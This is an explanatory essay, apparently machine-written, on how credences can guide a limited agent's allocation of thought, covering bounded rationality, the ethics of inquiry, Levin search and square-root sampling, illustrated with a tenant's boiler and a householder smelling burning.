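# Probabilities as decisions about where to spend computation

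## Why a limited thinker must choose what to think about

A bounded agent has limited time, memory and computation. Every person is one, and so is every computer program that has to act in the world. A bounded agent cannot work through every possibility that bears on its decisions, so it must choose which to examine. People usually read a probability as an estimate of how likely something is. The thesis here is that a credence (an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, as a number from 0 to 1) also helps determine what the agent thinks about.

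The thesis has no single founder and draws on decision theory, psychology and computer science. It ranges from the mild claim that credences influence attention to the bold claim that a credence is a share of attention. Even the mild claim implies that an agent may overlook a disaster only because it seemed improbable before anyone had thought about it.

### The ideal agent and the cost of thinking

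The standard theory of rational choice leaves attention out. It starts from gambles, such as one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses, with equal chances of losing €10 and winning €20. To find the expected utility of a gamble, one multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

$$V(P) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$, and $u(x_i)$ measures how much the agent values that outcome. For someone who values every euro equally, the gamble is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20, or €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the gamble is worth nothing. An agent that maximizes expected utility chooses the act with the highest total.

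The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an ideal Bayesian agent. Its credences obey the rules of probability, it revises them in line with each new piece of evidence, and it always picks the act with the greatest expected utility. This agent never calculates, because the rules of probability require credence 1 in anything its evidence entails. It is therefore already certain of every mathematical truth, and if its evidence entails that some act is best, it is already certain of that too. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that follows from what one knows.

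Real people constantly fall short of this ideal. The textbook's example is an offer of £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. Almost nobody would win the money, even though the answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that almost everybody accepts. Chess is a larger example. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. Two ideal agents who cared only about winning would therefore agree to a draw, or one would resign, before the first move.

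These apparent failings are sometimes sensible. If someone offered €100 for naming the quadrillionth decimal digit of π, a sensible person would give each of the ten digits a credence of 1/10 and guess, which is worth €10 on average. Knowing the digit would make the offer worth €100, so working it out is worth at most €90. Alexander Yee, who wrote the π-computing program *y-cruncher*, lists the current record as 314 trillion digits, less than a third of the way there. According to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), that record took nearly 110 days of constant computation on one server, with 2.1 petabytes of storage. Extending it to more than three times its length would cost far more than €90.

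The ideal agent has no such problem. The digit follows from the definition of π, so the agent has credence 1 in the right digit and 0 in the other nine without spending any computation. Leonard Savage, who did much to build the modern theory, raised a similar case against it in 1967. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out that a person who bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize. He wanted to know whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected, but could not show, that the attempt would lead to paradox.

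In *The Algorithmic Mind*, Icard (2014) finds two problems in Savage's example. The first is how to describe the state of mind of someone who does not know the digit, even though it follows from things they do know. The second is how to judge which thinking is worth the effort. Icard considers the second more pressing, and it is also closer to the question of where attention should go.

### Rationality within limits

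Faster computers would not make the ideal achievable. In general, an agent with opinions about fifty logically independent propositions needs a probability for every combination of their truth and falsity. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts the number of combinations at 2^50, or more than a quadrillion. Treating some of the propositions as probabilistically independent greatly reduces the number of probabilities needed, but the exact calculations generally remain infeasible even then.

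In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed basing a theory of rational choice on the computing power that people and other organisms actually have. He introduced the term "bounded rationality" for this program two years later. The 1955 paper separates the options open to an agent from those the agent considers, which may be far fewer, and it lets the agent stop at an option that is good enough. For example, a person selling a house can set an acceptable price, say $15,000, and take the first offer above it without knowing what later buyers might have paid.

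Simon used chess to estimate how much work this saves. A player who follows the procedure looks for positions that are clearly won, picks a move that seems to lead to one of them, and then checks the opponent's possible replies. If a reply spoils the plan, the player drops the move and tries another. Sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10^24 legal sequences. In the two positions that Simon worked through, the procedure let the player examine fewer than 100 and skip the rest. The estimate is rough, but the gap is so wide that its exact size hardly matters.

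In chess, leaving lines unexamined can be perfectly safe. Once a player has found a move that wins against every reply, no unexamined line could improve on it. Most decisions outside games have no such check. Simon's agents do not need probabilities to decide what to look at. The house seller adjusts the asking price by watching the offers come in, "without ever making probability calculations". The thesis that credences partly determine what an agent examines therefore goes beyond what Simon showed, which is that a limited agent must leave most things unexamined.

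Work on three neighbouring questions bears on that claim. The first concerns logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, because one has not worked it out. What credence should an agent have in a claim that its own knowledge already settles? One tenth seems right for the digit of π, yet the standard rules forbid it. The statistician I. J. Good suggested imagining an accomplice who knows the digit and gives away only part of the information, so that one can be coherently unsure about what the accomplice knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, reasonably, that this changes the subject. Another proposal in the same entry counts an event as "apparently possible" until the agent has found that it conflicts with the agent's information. That seems a better fit for a bounded agent, since what is possible for it then depends on how much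 work it has done. (Logical induction, a more recent and more formal answer, comes up later.)

Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do next and when to stop. Icard traces the problem to Alan Turing's remark in 1950 that a logical system permits a very large number of next steps at every stage, and that the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. Both reasoners may be sound, because deriving true but useless conclusions breaks no rule of logic. A common measure for making the choice is the value of computation, which is how much a further step of thought is expected to improve a decision, minus a penalty for the time and other resources the step uses.

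In psychology, resource-rational analysis explains how people think as the best use of their limited cognitive resources. In one example that Icard discusses, Vul and colleagues (2009) modelled a person who decides by drawing samples from the possibilities in mind, where each sample uses a fixed amount of resources. In many cases the best choice was to draw a single sample and act on it, so behavior that looks careless may be efficient. But Icard warns that the calculation only compares different numbers of samples, and a method that doesn't use samples might do better than any of them. This warning applies to much of this work.

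### From low credence to no examination

Suppose a tenant wakes up with a headache most mornings in winter. The likely causes are bad sleep, too much coffee and long hours at a screen. The boiler could also be leaking carbon monoxide, but the tenant would put the probability of that at 1 in 1,000. So the tenant goes to bed earlier, drinks less coffee and books an eye test, without thinking about the boiler. The tenant already knows that the headaches disappear on weekends away and that the flatmate has them too, but would have to think about the boiler to connect these facts with it. The probability therefore stays at 1 in 1,000, and the boiler continues to seem not worth thinking about.

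An ideal agent could not get stuck like this, because its credences would already reflect everything it knew. A bounded agent can easily get stuck because it does not examine a possibility that seems improbable, and so finds nothing that would make the possibility seem more probable.

The starting figure may be correct. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 tenants with winter headaches has a leaking boiler, and 20 of the tenants, including that one, know both of the telling facts. If all 1,000 stopped to think about their boilers, those 20 should move to 1 in 20 and the other 980 to zero, so the average would still be 1 in 1,000. The average must stay the same for any agent with coherent expectations. Icard states the principle for estimates of how good an action is: the present estimate should equal the average of the estimates the agent might hold after investigating, weighted by how likely each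 result is. A tenant therefore cannot justify thinking about the boiler on the grounds that it would probably raise the number, since for 980 of the 1,000 it would lower it. Failing to think about it harms the other 20, who stay at 1 in 1,000 when what they already know supports a figure fifty times higher.

Economists have studied a similar loop. In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) model a person who has a mistaken picture of the world and ignores any information which that picture implies is irrelevant. Some errors survive, but others come to light by accident, because the information the person does attend to conflicts with the mistaken picture. The tenant might escape the loop in a similar way if an engineer who came about the radiators noticed the boiler. The economists discuss errors of a general kind, such as a false belief about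 what consumers want. Applying their idea to rare and severe events is an inference, though it seems a small one.

The loop should do the most damage with those events. When something is common and mild, experience corrects people who underrate it. Somebody who never checks the forecast gets wet a few times and starts checking. Rare events provide very little such correction. If an event has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, ten years will pass without it about 90% of the time. At 1 in 1,000, the figure is 99%. Ten quiet years are thus nearly as likely in the first case as in the second, although the first event is ten times as likely in any given year. And if the event is severe, the first correction may come too late to help.

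How much thought a possibility deserves also depends on how bad it would be. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions that designers of artificial agents often add a process that chooses how precisely to calculate, since more effort is worthwhile when a lot is at stake. An agent that divides its attention by credence alone gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of a stained carpet as much thought as a 1 in 1,000 chance of death.

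A bounded agent cannot examine every possibility. Too many deserve a credence of 1 in 1,000 or less, and almost all of these are safe to ignore, so the agent needs a way to pick out the few that are not. The first step is to distinguish a credence from a share of attention, since the two are easy to confuse. The agent then needs rules for dividing a fixed amount of thinking among hypotheses and for deciding when to stop. Next, it has to separate the low probabilities it has investigated from those it has merely assumed, and decide which improbable disasters deserve thought because of what is at stake. The same steps apply to how an AI system uses probabilities to direct its search, to failures too rare to show up in testing, and to the limited budget of the people who oversee such systems.

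## Telling a degree of belief from a share of attention

The tenant with the winter headaches has a credence of 1 in 1,000 that the boiler is leaking. The tenant also has an evening to think about the headaches, and spends some fraction of that thinking on the boiler. This fraction is an attention share, the part of an agent's available computation that goes to one possibility. The two numbers are easy to confuse because both lie between 0 and 1, and here both are tiny.

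Someone who says that probabilities are decisions about where to spend computation could mean any of three things. On the causal reading, credences influence what an agent thinks about, much as hunger does. On the functional reading, guiding thought is part of what credences are for, so a number that had no effect on the agent's thinking would hardly count as a credence. On the constitutive reading, a credence is a share of attention, so having a credence of 1 in 1,000 that there is a leak consists of giving the leak a thousandth of one's thinking.

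The constitutive reading resembles the older betting interpretation of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, which identifies a credence with a betting rate. Someone who would pay up to 80p for a bet that returns £1 if it rains has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Eriksson and Rabinowicz, in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, argue that credences and betting rates can differ, because a bet can affect whether the thing bet on happens. A guest may be almost certain that nobody will mention gambling at dinner, but would be foolish to offer a bet on it across the table, because the offer would itself mention gambling. Attention can interfere in a similar way. The tenant may be almost certain of getting through tomorrow without thinking about the boiler. If that credence were the share of tomorrow's attention given to the claim, the tenant would spend most of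 the day thinking about a claim that concerns the boiler, which would make the claim false.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* offers a stronger model for the functional reading. It considers defining strength of belief partly by the choices an agent is disposed to make, while allowing that beliefs do not settle choices without goals. In a functional account of attention, credences can likewise help direct thought, but only together with what the agent cares about and how much computation thinking takes.

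### Changing the stakes but not the evidence

To tell a degree of belief from a share of attention, one can hold the agent's evidence fixed and change the stakes or the amount of computation that thinking takes. Only the share of attention should change.

Suppose ten minutes' thought would settle whether the boiler leaks, and the tenant will otherwise do nothing about it. Those ten minutes are worth the tenant's credence in a leak multiplied by the harm they could prevent. If the credence is one in 1,000 and the tenant would pay £1,000 to avoid the harm, they are worth £1, and a tenant who values ten minutes at £5 should think about something else. If a friend with a weak heart then moves in for the winter and the harm at stake rises to £1 million, the same ten minutes are worth £1,000. Even at the original £1, thinking about the boiler is worthwhile on an empty evening, when the tenant values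 ten minutes at only 50p.

The credence should stay at 1 in 1,000 throughout, because neither a friend's weak heart nor an empty evening is evidence of a faulty boiler. The attention share should rise from nothing to ten minutes' worth. So for a sensible agent the two cannot be the same number. (A badly organized mind might still use one number for both jobs.)

The test needs a refinement, because the tenant thinks harder once the friend has moved in, and this may change the credence even without new evidence. Across all 1,000 tenants, though, the average credence should stay the same. A rise would suggest that the change was partly due to fear, and a fall would suggest hope. The refined test works on a long record of judgments but is of little use for a single one.

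### Certainty and the two kinds of thinking

An agent that is certain of something seems to have nothing left to check, but if a credence were a share of attention, that agent would think about nothing else. In *Inquiry and Belief* (2019), the philosopher Jane Friedman defends a related rule for full belief, the all-or-nothing attitude of thinking that something is so. The rule, which she calls "Don't Believe and Inquire", is that one should not believe a complete answer to a question while trying to answer it. In one of her examples, the fictional detective Inspector Morse has shot a doctor. He goes to the scene, asks questions and takes notes, but he is not inquiring into who did it, because he already knows. The rule allows double-checking, as long as the person puts the belief on hold first.

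Still, the guilty Morse must be thinking hard about the murder, because he has to work out what an innocent detective would ask next and which traces he has missed. His case illustrates a distinction that Friedman does not draw. "Thinking whether" is computation spent on finding out if a possibility is true. "Thinking what follows" is computation spent on working out consequences and plans, supposing it is true. All of Morse's thinking about the murder is of the second kind.

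A small model shows how each kind of thinking depends on credence. Let $p$ be the agent's credence in a hypothesis. The agent must act as if the hypothesis is true or as if it is false, and gains one unit for getting it right. Without further thought, the agent picks the likelier option and expects $\max(p, 1-p)$. Thought that settled the matter would guarantee the full unit, so thinking whether is worth at most

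$$1 - \max(p,\, 1-p) = \min(p,\, 1-p)$$

Suppose instead that the agent could prepare a plan that gains one unit if the hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false. Working out what follows from the hypothesis is then worth an expected $p$ units.

| Credence | Most that thinking whether is worth | Worth of thinking what follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
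| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The columns agree up to a credence of one half, so the objection from certainty applies only to likely possibilities. With equal stakes, both kinds of thinking about an improbable possibility are worth more as its credence rises. This does not determine how much effort the possibility should get, because the tenth minute of thinking may achieve less than the first.

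In practice the two kinds of thinking overlap. A tenant who supposes the boiler is leaking and works out what would follow might soon think of the flatmate's headaches and the weekends away, and see these familiar facts as evidence.

### Beliefs that close a question

Friedman argues that no credence, however high, closes a question the way full belief does. Suppose somebody tosses four fair coins out of sight. The chance that all four landed heads is 1 in 16, so one's credence that they did not should be 0.9375, but a person with money on the outcome can sensibly go on wondering. With twenty coins the credence passes 0.999999, and wondering is still sensible. Friedman extends the argument to infinitely many tosses, where the probability of all heads is zero, and thinks one could sensibly check even then. Some readers may reject that last step, but the finite cases are enough to show that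 a credence does not by itself determine whether a question deserves more thought.

Richard Holton, whose view Friedman discusses, argues that people form full beliefs because their memory and reasoning are limited. Someone who kept every possibility open would have too many contingency plans to manage, so people settle many questions and build on the answers, just as they form intentions so that they can stop deliberating about what to do. Someone who has chosen a restaurant after reading many reviews does well to ignore one more review, but not news of a fire in the kitchen. People have to use a fairly crude filter for what to ignore, because weighing each new item carefully would already reopen the question.

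Holton calls a possibility live if a person takes it into account in reasoning and planning. Holton gives some probability to a rogue meteor striking tomorrow, but makes no plans for it. No fixed probability threshold can separate live possibilities from the rest, because two possibilities might each fall just below it while the chance that at least one is true lies above it. Holton also doubts that people have credences at all, but the argument about limited deliberation doesn't require this.

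Friedman's claim is narrower than Holton's. She holds that someone who believes an answer is not inquiring into the question now, which leaves open how easily the question might reopen. High stakes can reopen it. A surgeon about to remove an arm ought to check again which arm it is. Since one ought not to inquire into a question while believing an answer to it, Friedman concludes that the surgeon ought not to believe the answer yet. The surgeon's credence might be 0.999 both in the operating theatre and in a quiz. So in the stakes test, full belief behaves more like a share of attention than like a credence. This suggests that full belief is the part of ordinary psychology closest to a decision about computation, namely a decision to spend no more on the question for now.

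The book chapter *Inquiry* adopts Friedman's view of belief as part of its argument that knowledge is interest-relative, meaning that what a person knows depends partly on that person's interests. It treats evidence as interest-relative too. If that is right, changing the stakes may also change the evidence. The tenant's case still seems fairly safe from this problem, since what the tenant remembers about the headaches does not change when the friend moves in.

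### Wishful thinking and working hypotheses

People judge decisions by their results and beliefs by their fit with the evidence. An agent that treated beliefs as decisions could lower a credence because an investigation would be unpleasant, or raise it because the possibility deserved a closer look. If a tenant did this, dreading the price of a new boiler would give them a reason to think the old one safe. Deciding to spend one hour of a three-hour evening on the boiler would lead them to believe there was a one in three chance of a leak, even if the evidence pointed to a much lower one.

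In *Rational Hypothesis*, Palmira discusses a case of this kind from the philosopher Roderick Firth. An atheist scientist can win a grant from a religious organization only by coming to believe in God, and the grant would pay for research leading to many true beliefs. Changing the belief for that reason would still be irrational.

Palmira proposes that a separate attitude, called hypothesis, directs inquiry. A person who hypothesizes something leans towards it and uses it as a premise in further investigation, without treating the question as settled. A hypothesis is rational if the person forms it competently and it promotes the best feasible progress on that question or a related one. It can be rational even when the evidence does not support believing it. Palmira's example is Sophie, a philosopher who holds one side of an evenly divided dispute. The research he cites suggests that people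 reason more efficiently for views they hold than for views they merely consider, and that groups with real disagreements do better than groups whose members only play devil's advocate.

A further argument, from Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens, concerns a scientific community with two rival projects. Each new researcher adds less to a project than the last, so not everyone should join the likelier one. To take an invented example, suppose the community has credences of 0.8 and 0.2 in the rival theories, and if a project's theory is true, each researcher on it halves the chance that the project fails. To maximize the chance of success, a community of two should put both researchers on the likelier theory, a community of ten should split six to four, and a community of a hundred should split 51 to 49. The likelier theory's share of the effort falls from 100% to 51% as the community grows,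 while its credence stays at 0.8.

Palmira's separation of hypothesis from belief seems right, and it answers the objection from wishful thinking. But hypothesis may be the wrong attitude for considering improbable disasters, because on Palmira's account it is involuntary and requires a leaning towards the claim, and the tenant has no leaning towards a leak. Supposing for the sake of argument that the boiler leaks requires no such leaning.

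Friedman also argues, in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020), that rules for inquiry can conflict with rules for belief. The example is a person who spends an hour outside Grand Central Station counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. Under a rule for inquiry, anyone who wants to answer a question ought to take the necessary means, so the counter has to ignore the passers-by and most of what could be worked out from existing knowledge. Under a standard rule for belief, however, a person may always believe what the evidence strongly supports. The rule for belief can therefore permit forming a belief that the rule for inquiry forbids. Similarly, the tenant could spend the evening on an exemplary inquiry into sleep and coffee and still leave the credence in a leak at 1 in 1,000, when the tenant's own knowledge supports 1 in 20.

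Friedman concludes that both sets of rules belong to a single subject, which would have to change to accommodate them. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, replies that the rules of inquiry are practical. *An instrumentalist unification of zetetic and epistemic reasons* (2021) derives reasons to inquire and reasons to believe from one general principle. McWilliams, in *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire*, argues that the duty to fit one's beliefs to one's evidence sometimes includes a duty to inquire, particularly when the evidence is complex. McWilliams's argument suits the tenant, who cannot reach 1 in 20 without some thinking. But none of these positions makes a credence an instruction about what to think about next.

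### One computation for several hypotheses

The probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities add up. If an agent gives each possible value of a distant digit of π a credence of 1/10, the ten credences sum to 1. Shares of attention need not add up this way, because a single computation of the digit tests all ten values at once. If the whole computation counts towards every value, the shares sum to 10. Dividing the computation equally among the values gives each a share of 1/10, which happens to match the credences. But if the agent had some reason to give the value 7 a credence of 1/2, the computation would be the same, so the shares would stay at 1/10 and no longer match.

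Palmira describes the same overlap in larger inquiries. Work on whether some knowledge is independent of experience also helps with whether some statements are true by meaning alone, because the arguments and methods are similar. It does not help explain what Napoleon did wrong at Waterloo. So how much thinking a possibility receives depends partly on which other questions the agent is asking. This is a serious problem for the constitutive reading, which requires attention shares to obey the rules of probability. The other two readings do not require this, so they can accept the dependence.

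### What a credence might be made of

The best case for the constitutive reading comes from work on how minds represent uncertainty. *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* (Icard) treats a subjective probability as a mental model's tendency to produce a given possibility when the mind samples from it. Suppose the tenant looks for an explanation by calling up causes of headaches one at a time, and a leak comes up once in every 1,000 draws. If the tenant also spends equally long thinking about each draw, the leak's share of attention will in the long run equal the tenant's credence in it.

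The long run may take a great many draws, since ten would miss the leak 99% of the time. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater note in *The Bayesian Sampler* (2020) that probability estimates based directly on frequencies in a sample tend to be extreme. After ten draws, the tenant's estimate could be zero or one tenth but nothing in between.

Sampling can also fail the stakes test. Davis reports in *Rational representations of uncertainty* that the best method for some agents with limited resources is utility-weighted sampling, which gives extra weight to unlikely events with extreme consequences. A sampling tendency that responds to stakes is useful, but it is a share of attention, and the agent would have to correct for the extra weight to recover a degree of belief.

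Davis mainly argues that research on bounded agents has focused too narrowly on sampling. Researchers using resource-rational analysis should ask which way of representing uncertainty suits the task, as well as which method of calculation does. In Davis's example, an observer watches a shopper in a mall and tries to predict what the shopper will do next. One observer might imagine possible destinations one after another. Another might keep a short list of shops with a probability beside each, and look up the numbers as needed. The second observer has credences without any sampling, so credences cannot be sampling in general, although they may be in some minds.

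Buchanan and Dogramaci hold, in *Belief about Probability* (2024), that a credence is a belief about evidential probability, which is how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim. A high credence in rain is the belief that rain is likely, so the number is part of what the person believes. If they are right, a credence is not a share of attention, just as the belief that a jar is half full is not half a belief.

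*Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz, 2025) defends a similar view against an awkward case. Amy learns from a reliable mathematician that her package has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true, say that the quadrillionth digit of π is odd. Amy knows that her evidence settles the matter, so the evidential probability is 0 or 1, yet a credence of one half seems reasonable. Lennertz replies that Amy can accept a probability of one half, in the sense of letting it guide her actions in a given context, without being committed to its truth. In one version of the reply, this acceptance is a credence. That version fits the functional reading well, because one half is a number Amy can act on while the mathematics remains undone.

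### The reading that survives

The constitutive reading fails as a general account. At most, it describes particular minds or machines in which one number serves as both the degree of belief and the share of attention, and the stakes test is a reason to distrust them. The causal reading is safe but claims little, since many things influence what people think about and most have no special connection with probability.

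The functional reading holds in a moderate form. Credences are partly for guiding thought, along with guiding choices and keeping track of the evidence. Guiding thought well requires an allocation rule, a formula that turns credences, and sometimes stakes and the effort required, into shares of attention. The simplest rule gives each possibility a share of attention equal to its credence. That equality is a policy, which an agent can change without changing its mind about the facts. The tenant can spend ten minutes thinking about the boiler while remaining almost certain that nothing is wrong with it.

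## Dividing a fixed amount of thinking among hypotheses

Suppose a householder wakes in the night to a faint smell of burning. The smell has exactly one source, which could be dust on a heater, a neighbour's cooking, a failing phone charger or a smouldering wire inside a wall. The householder's credences in these explanations are 0.90, 0.09, 0.0099 and 0.0001, respectively. If the householder divided their thinking in proportion to these credences, the wire would get one ten-thousandth of it.

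Whether that is the right amount depends on what the householder wants. Someone who wants to find the cause as soon as possible should divide their thinking differently from someone who wants the best chance of finding it within five minutes. The right amount also depends on whether the householder can remember what they have ruled out, and on how quickly further thought about the same explanation stops being useful.

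### Shares equal to credences

Proportional shares make the most sense for a thinker who can recognize a right answer but cannot tell when to give up on a wrong one. Anyone searching for a program that solves a given problem is in this position. They can run a candidate and check its output, but a candidate that has produced nothing after an hour might be about to finish or run forever.

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method for such problems, now called Levin search. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* sets out the steps, and its journal version says that Levin attributed similar ideas to Adleman. The searcher starts with a probability $P$ for each candidate program and a small time limit $T$, and runs each candidate for at most $P \times T$ steps. If none of them solves the problem, the searcher doubles $T$ and starts again. This is much like running all the candidates at once,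 each at a speed proportional to its probability. A program that needs $t$ steps and gets a fraction $P$ of the machine's time finishes after $t/P$ total steps.

Suppose a minute of thought about any explanation of the smell would confirm it if it were true, and no amount of thought would confirm it if it were false. With proportional shares, the householder would find the cause after 1.1 minutes if it were the heater, 11 if it were the cooking, 101 if it were the charger, and 10,000, or nearly a week, if it were the wire.

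Restarting with a doubled limit adds to these times. Solomonoff (1986), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, puts the total at less than $2t/P$. A direct count gives a bound of $4t/P$, because the limit that finally suffices can be almost twice $t/P$, and the earlier rounds together can take almost as long as the last one. If the householder began with a limit of one minute and used each round in full, confirming the wire would take about 32,800 minutes. For most purposes, a factor of two or four matters much less than the division by $P$.

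Schmidhuber calls a search "bias-optimal" if it is certain to find, within any total time, every solution whose running time is at most its probability times that total. The "bias" is the set of starting probabilities. If this is guaranteed only for running times up to one eighth as long, the search is 8-bias-optimal. Schmidhuber's *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* gives that figure for OOPS, a program that works through a series of tasks and reuses its earlier solutions. OOPS can lose a factor of two by spending half its time on extensions of its latest successful program, another by doubling the time limit, and a third by undoing the effects of failed candidates.

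These guarantees are of little use when the right answer starts with a tiny probability. If each extra bit in a program halves its probability, the search takes $2^{500}$ times a 500-bit program's own running time to finish running it. That multiple is finite but too large to be practical, a point Schmidhuber credits to Levin.

Better starting probabilities can make a search much faster. Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. In a week on a personal computer, it could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks. Schmidhuber then trained it on an easier task, writing a string of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. Within a few more days, it found a program that solved the puzzle for every number of disks up to 30, which takes more than a billion moves. OOPS had reused code from the easier task to change the probabilities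 of what to try next, which made the search about 1,000 times faster.

Solomonoff proves that the method takes at most twice as long as the fastest possible search if the searcher's probabilities contain everything it knows about the problem, and if it can learn how long a candidate takes only by trying it. If the searcher also revises its probabilities along the way, the factor is four. The condition about knowledge is demanding, and Solomonoff warns against concluding that the theorem solves most of artificial intelligence, since somebody still has to translate what is known into probabilities. (Levin tree search, a relative of the method for exploring branching sequences of steps, comes up later.)

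Proportional shares are also exactly right for one particular goal. Let $p_i$ be the credence in explanation $i$, $q_i$ its share of the thinking and $t_i$ the time it needs. If it is true, the wait is $t_i/q_i$. The expected logarithm of the wait is

$$\sum_i p_i \ln \frac{t_i}{q_i} = \sum_i p_i \ln t_i - \sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

Only the last sum depends on the shares. With shares that add up to 1, the total is smallest when $p_i/q_i$ is the same for every explanation, which means $q_i = p_i$. Someone with this goal minds a delay from one minute to two minutes as much as one from one week to two weeks. That is reasonable for a problem that might take minutes or years, but odd when the wall may be on fire.

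Proportional shares do badly on the ordinary average wait. The 0.9 chance of waiting 1.11 minutes adds one minute to the average, and so does the 0.0001 chance of waiting 10,000 minutes. The cooking and the charger add a minute each, so the average is four minutes. Giving every explanation a quarter of the thinking would also take four minutes on average.

### Checking without a memory

The shares that minimize the average wait come from a problem about forgetting. Graduate Descent's *Sqrt-biased sampling* describes a chef with severe memory loss who is looking for a recipe in a cookbook. The chef can judge from the ingredients how likely each recipe is to be right, and would recognize the right one after trying it, but cannot remember which recipes have already failed. A half-asleep householder might be in a similar state. Each check takes a minute and shows whether one explanation is correct,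 but the householder forgets every negative result and may check the heater again.

*Selective Sampling with Information-Storage Constraints* (Jehiel and Steiner, 2019) studies a related agent in economics, who either acts on the latest piece of information or discards it and draws another. Forgetting is reasonable to model because storing results also takes resources.

If the householder checks explanation $i$ with probability $q_i$ each time, and $i$ is true, finding it takes $1/q_i$ checks on average. The expected number of checks is therefore

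$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

*To Catch Terrorists, Think Quantum Mechanically?* derives the best choice with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard way to find a minimum when the quantities must add up to a fixed total. Moving a little attention to explanation $i$ lowers the expected number of checks at a rate of $p_i/q_i^2$. If that rate were higher for one explanation than for another, moving attention between them would save time, so at the minimum it must be the same for all. This gives

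$$q_i = \frac{\sqrt{p_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{p_j}}$$

and an expected number of checks equal to $\left(\sum_i \sqrt{p_i}\right)^2$. The householder's best shares are 69.8% for the heater, 22.1% for the cooking, 7.3% for the charger and 0.74% for the wire. The wire gets 74 times as much attention as its credence alone would give it.

| True explanation | Average checks, proportional shares | Average checks, equal shares | Average checks, square-root shares |
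|---|---|---|---|
| Heater (0.90) | 1.11 | 4 | 1.43 |
| Cooking (0.09) | 11.1 | 4 | 4.53 |
| Charger (0.0099) | 101 | 4 | 13.7 |
| Wire (0.0001) | 10,000 | 4 | 136 |
| Average over the credences | 4 | 4 | 1.84 |

The square-root rule makes the householder slightly slower in the likely case and much faster in the unlikely ones. Proportional and equal shares give the same average search time for any credences, as long as none is zero, because $\sum_i p_i/p_i$ equals the number of explanations. A mind that samples explanations in proportion to its credences, and does not keep track of those it has ruled out, would therefore search no faster on average than one that ignored its credences. Icard's account of credences as sampling tendencies seems to allow for such a mind. It would have to sample explanations more evenly than in proportion to its credences to search well.

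The rule became known through an argument about airport security. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, Press (2009) considers a large population containing one wrongdoer and supposes that the authorities know each person's exact probability of being that wrongdoer. "Strong profiling", which means selecting people for extra screening at least in proportion to that probability, is inefficient because officers keep screening the same innocent people. Press told Scientific American's *Face Value* that a weaker form of profiling would work better. Press knew of no use of the rule before 1999, when it appeared in work on simulating molecules, but Marvin Minsky credited it to Solomonoff.

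Press also compares square-root sampling with the method of an "authoritarian" state that lists everybody in order of probability and screens each person once. With such a list, the householder would need 1.11 checks on average, so forgetting earlier checks raises the number by about two thirds. If the probability is inversely proportional to the square of a person's rank on the list, the ratio between the two methods grows with the logarithm of the population, and for a million people sampling takes about 14 times as many checks. For most of the other patterns Press examined, the two methods differ by a fairly small factor.

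The rule changes when a check can miss the true explanation. If each look at the true explanation has probability $s_i$ of revealing it, the expected number of looks is $\sum_i p_i/(q_i s_i)$, and the best shares are proportional to $\sqrt{p_i/s_i}$. The harder an explanation is to recognize, the more looks it should get. Press compares not giving it those extra looks to searching only under the lamppost. Suppose the wire could be smouldering at any of 100 places in the wall, and each look covers one place at random. Then $s$ is 1/100 for the wire, and its share rises from 0.74% to 6.9%.

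If the agent counts the 100 places as 100 separate explanations, each with a credence of one in a million, the result is the same 6.9%. The square-root rule therefore depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. This is harmless when the divisions correspond to real checks, as they do here, but the rule wastes attention on repetition if they are only different wordings of one idea. Proportional shares avoid this problem because 100 pieces of a credence add up to the original credence.

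The square-root rule also assumes that the credences are right, that missing one explanation is no worse than missing another, and that keeping a list is impossible or impractical. The last assumption fits a checkpoint in a crowd, a model with too many paths to list but where the right one is recognizable, and perhaps some reviews of AI behavior. It does not fit a fully awake householder with four explanations to consider.

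### Checking in order

A householder who remembers past checks never has to repeat one, provided each check is conclusive. Only the order of the checks then matters, and if they all take equally long, the householder should start with the most likely explanation and work down to the least likely. The expected time is 0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0099 × 3 + 0.0001 × 4, or 1.11 minutes. The householder will almost never have to check the wire, but if the wire is the cause, they will find it in the fourth minute. The forgetful householder would take 136 minutes on average to find it.

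When the checks take different lengths of time, the best order is by probability of success per minute, highest first. Solomonoff illustrated this with a gambling house that offers a set of bets with the same prize but different prices and chances of winning. A gambler can make each bet only once, and spends the least on average before winning by always taking the remaining bet with the highest probability of winning per dollar. The same rule applies to checks, with minutes in place of dollars.

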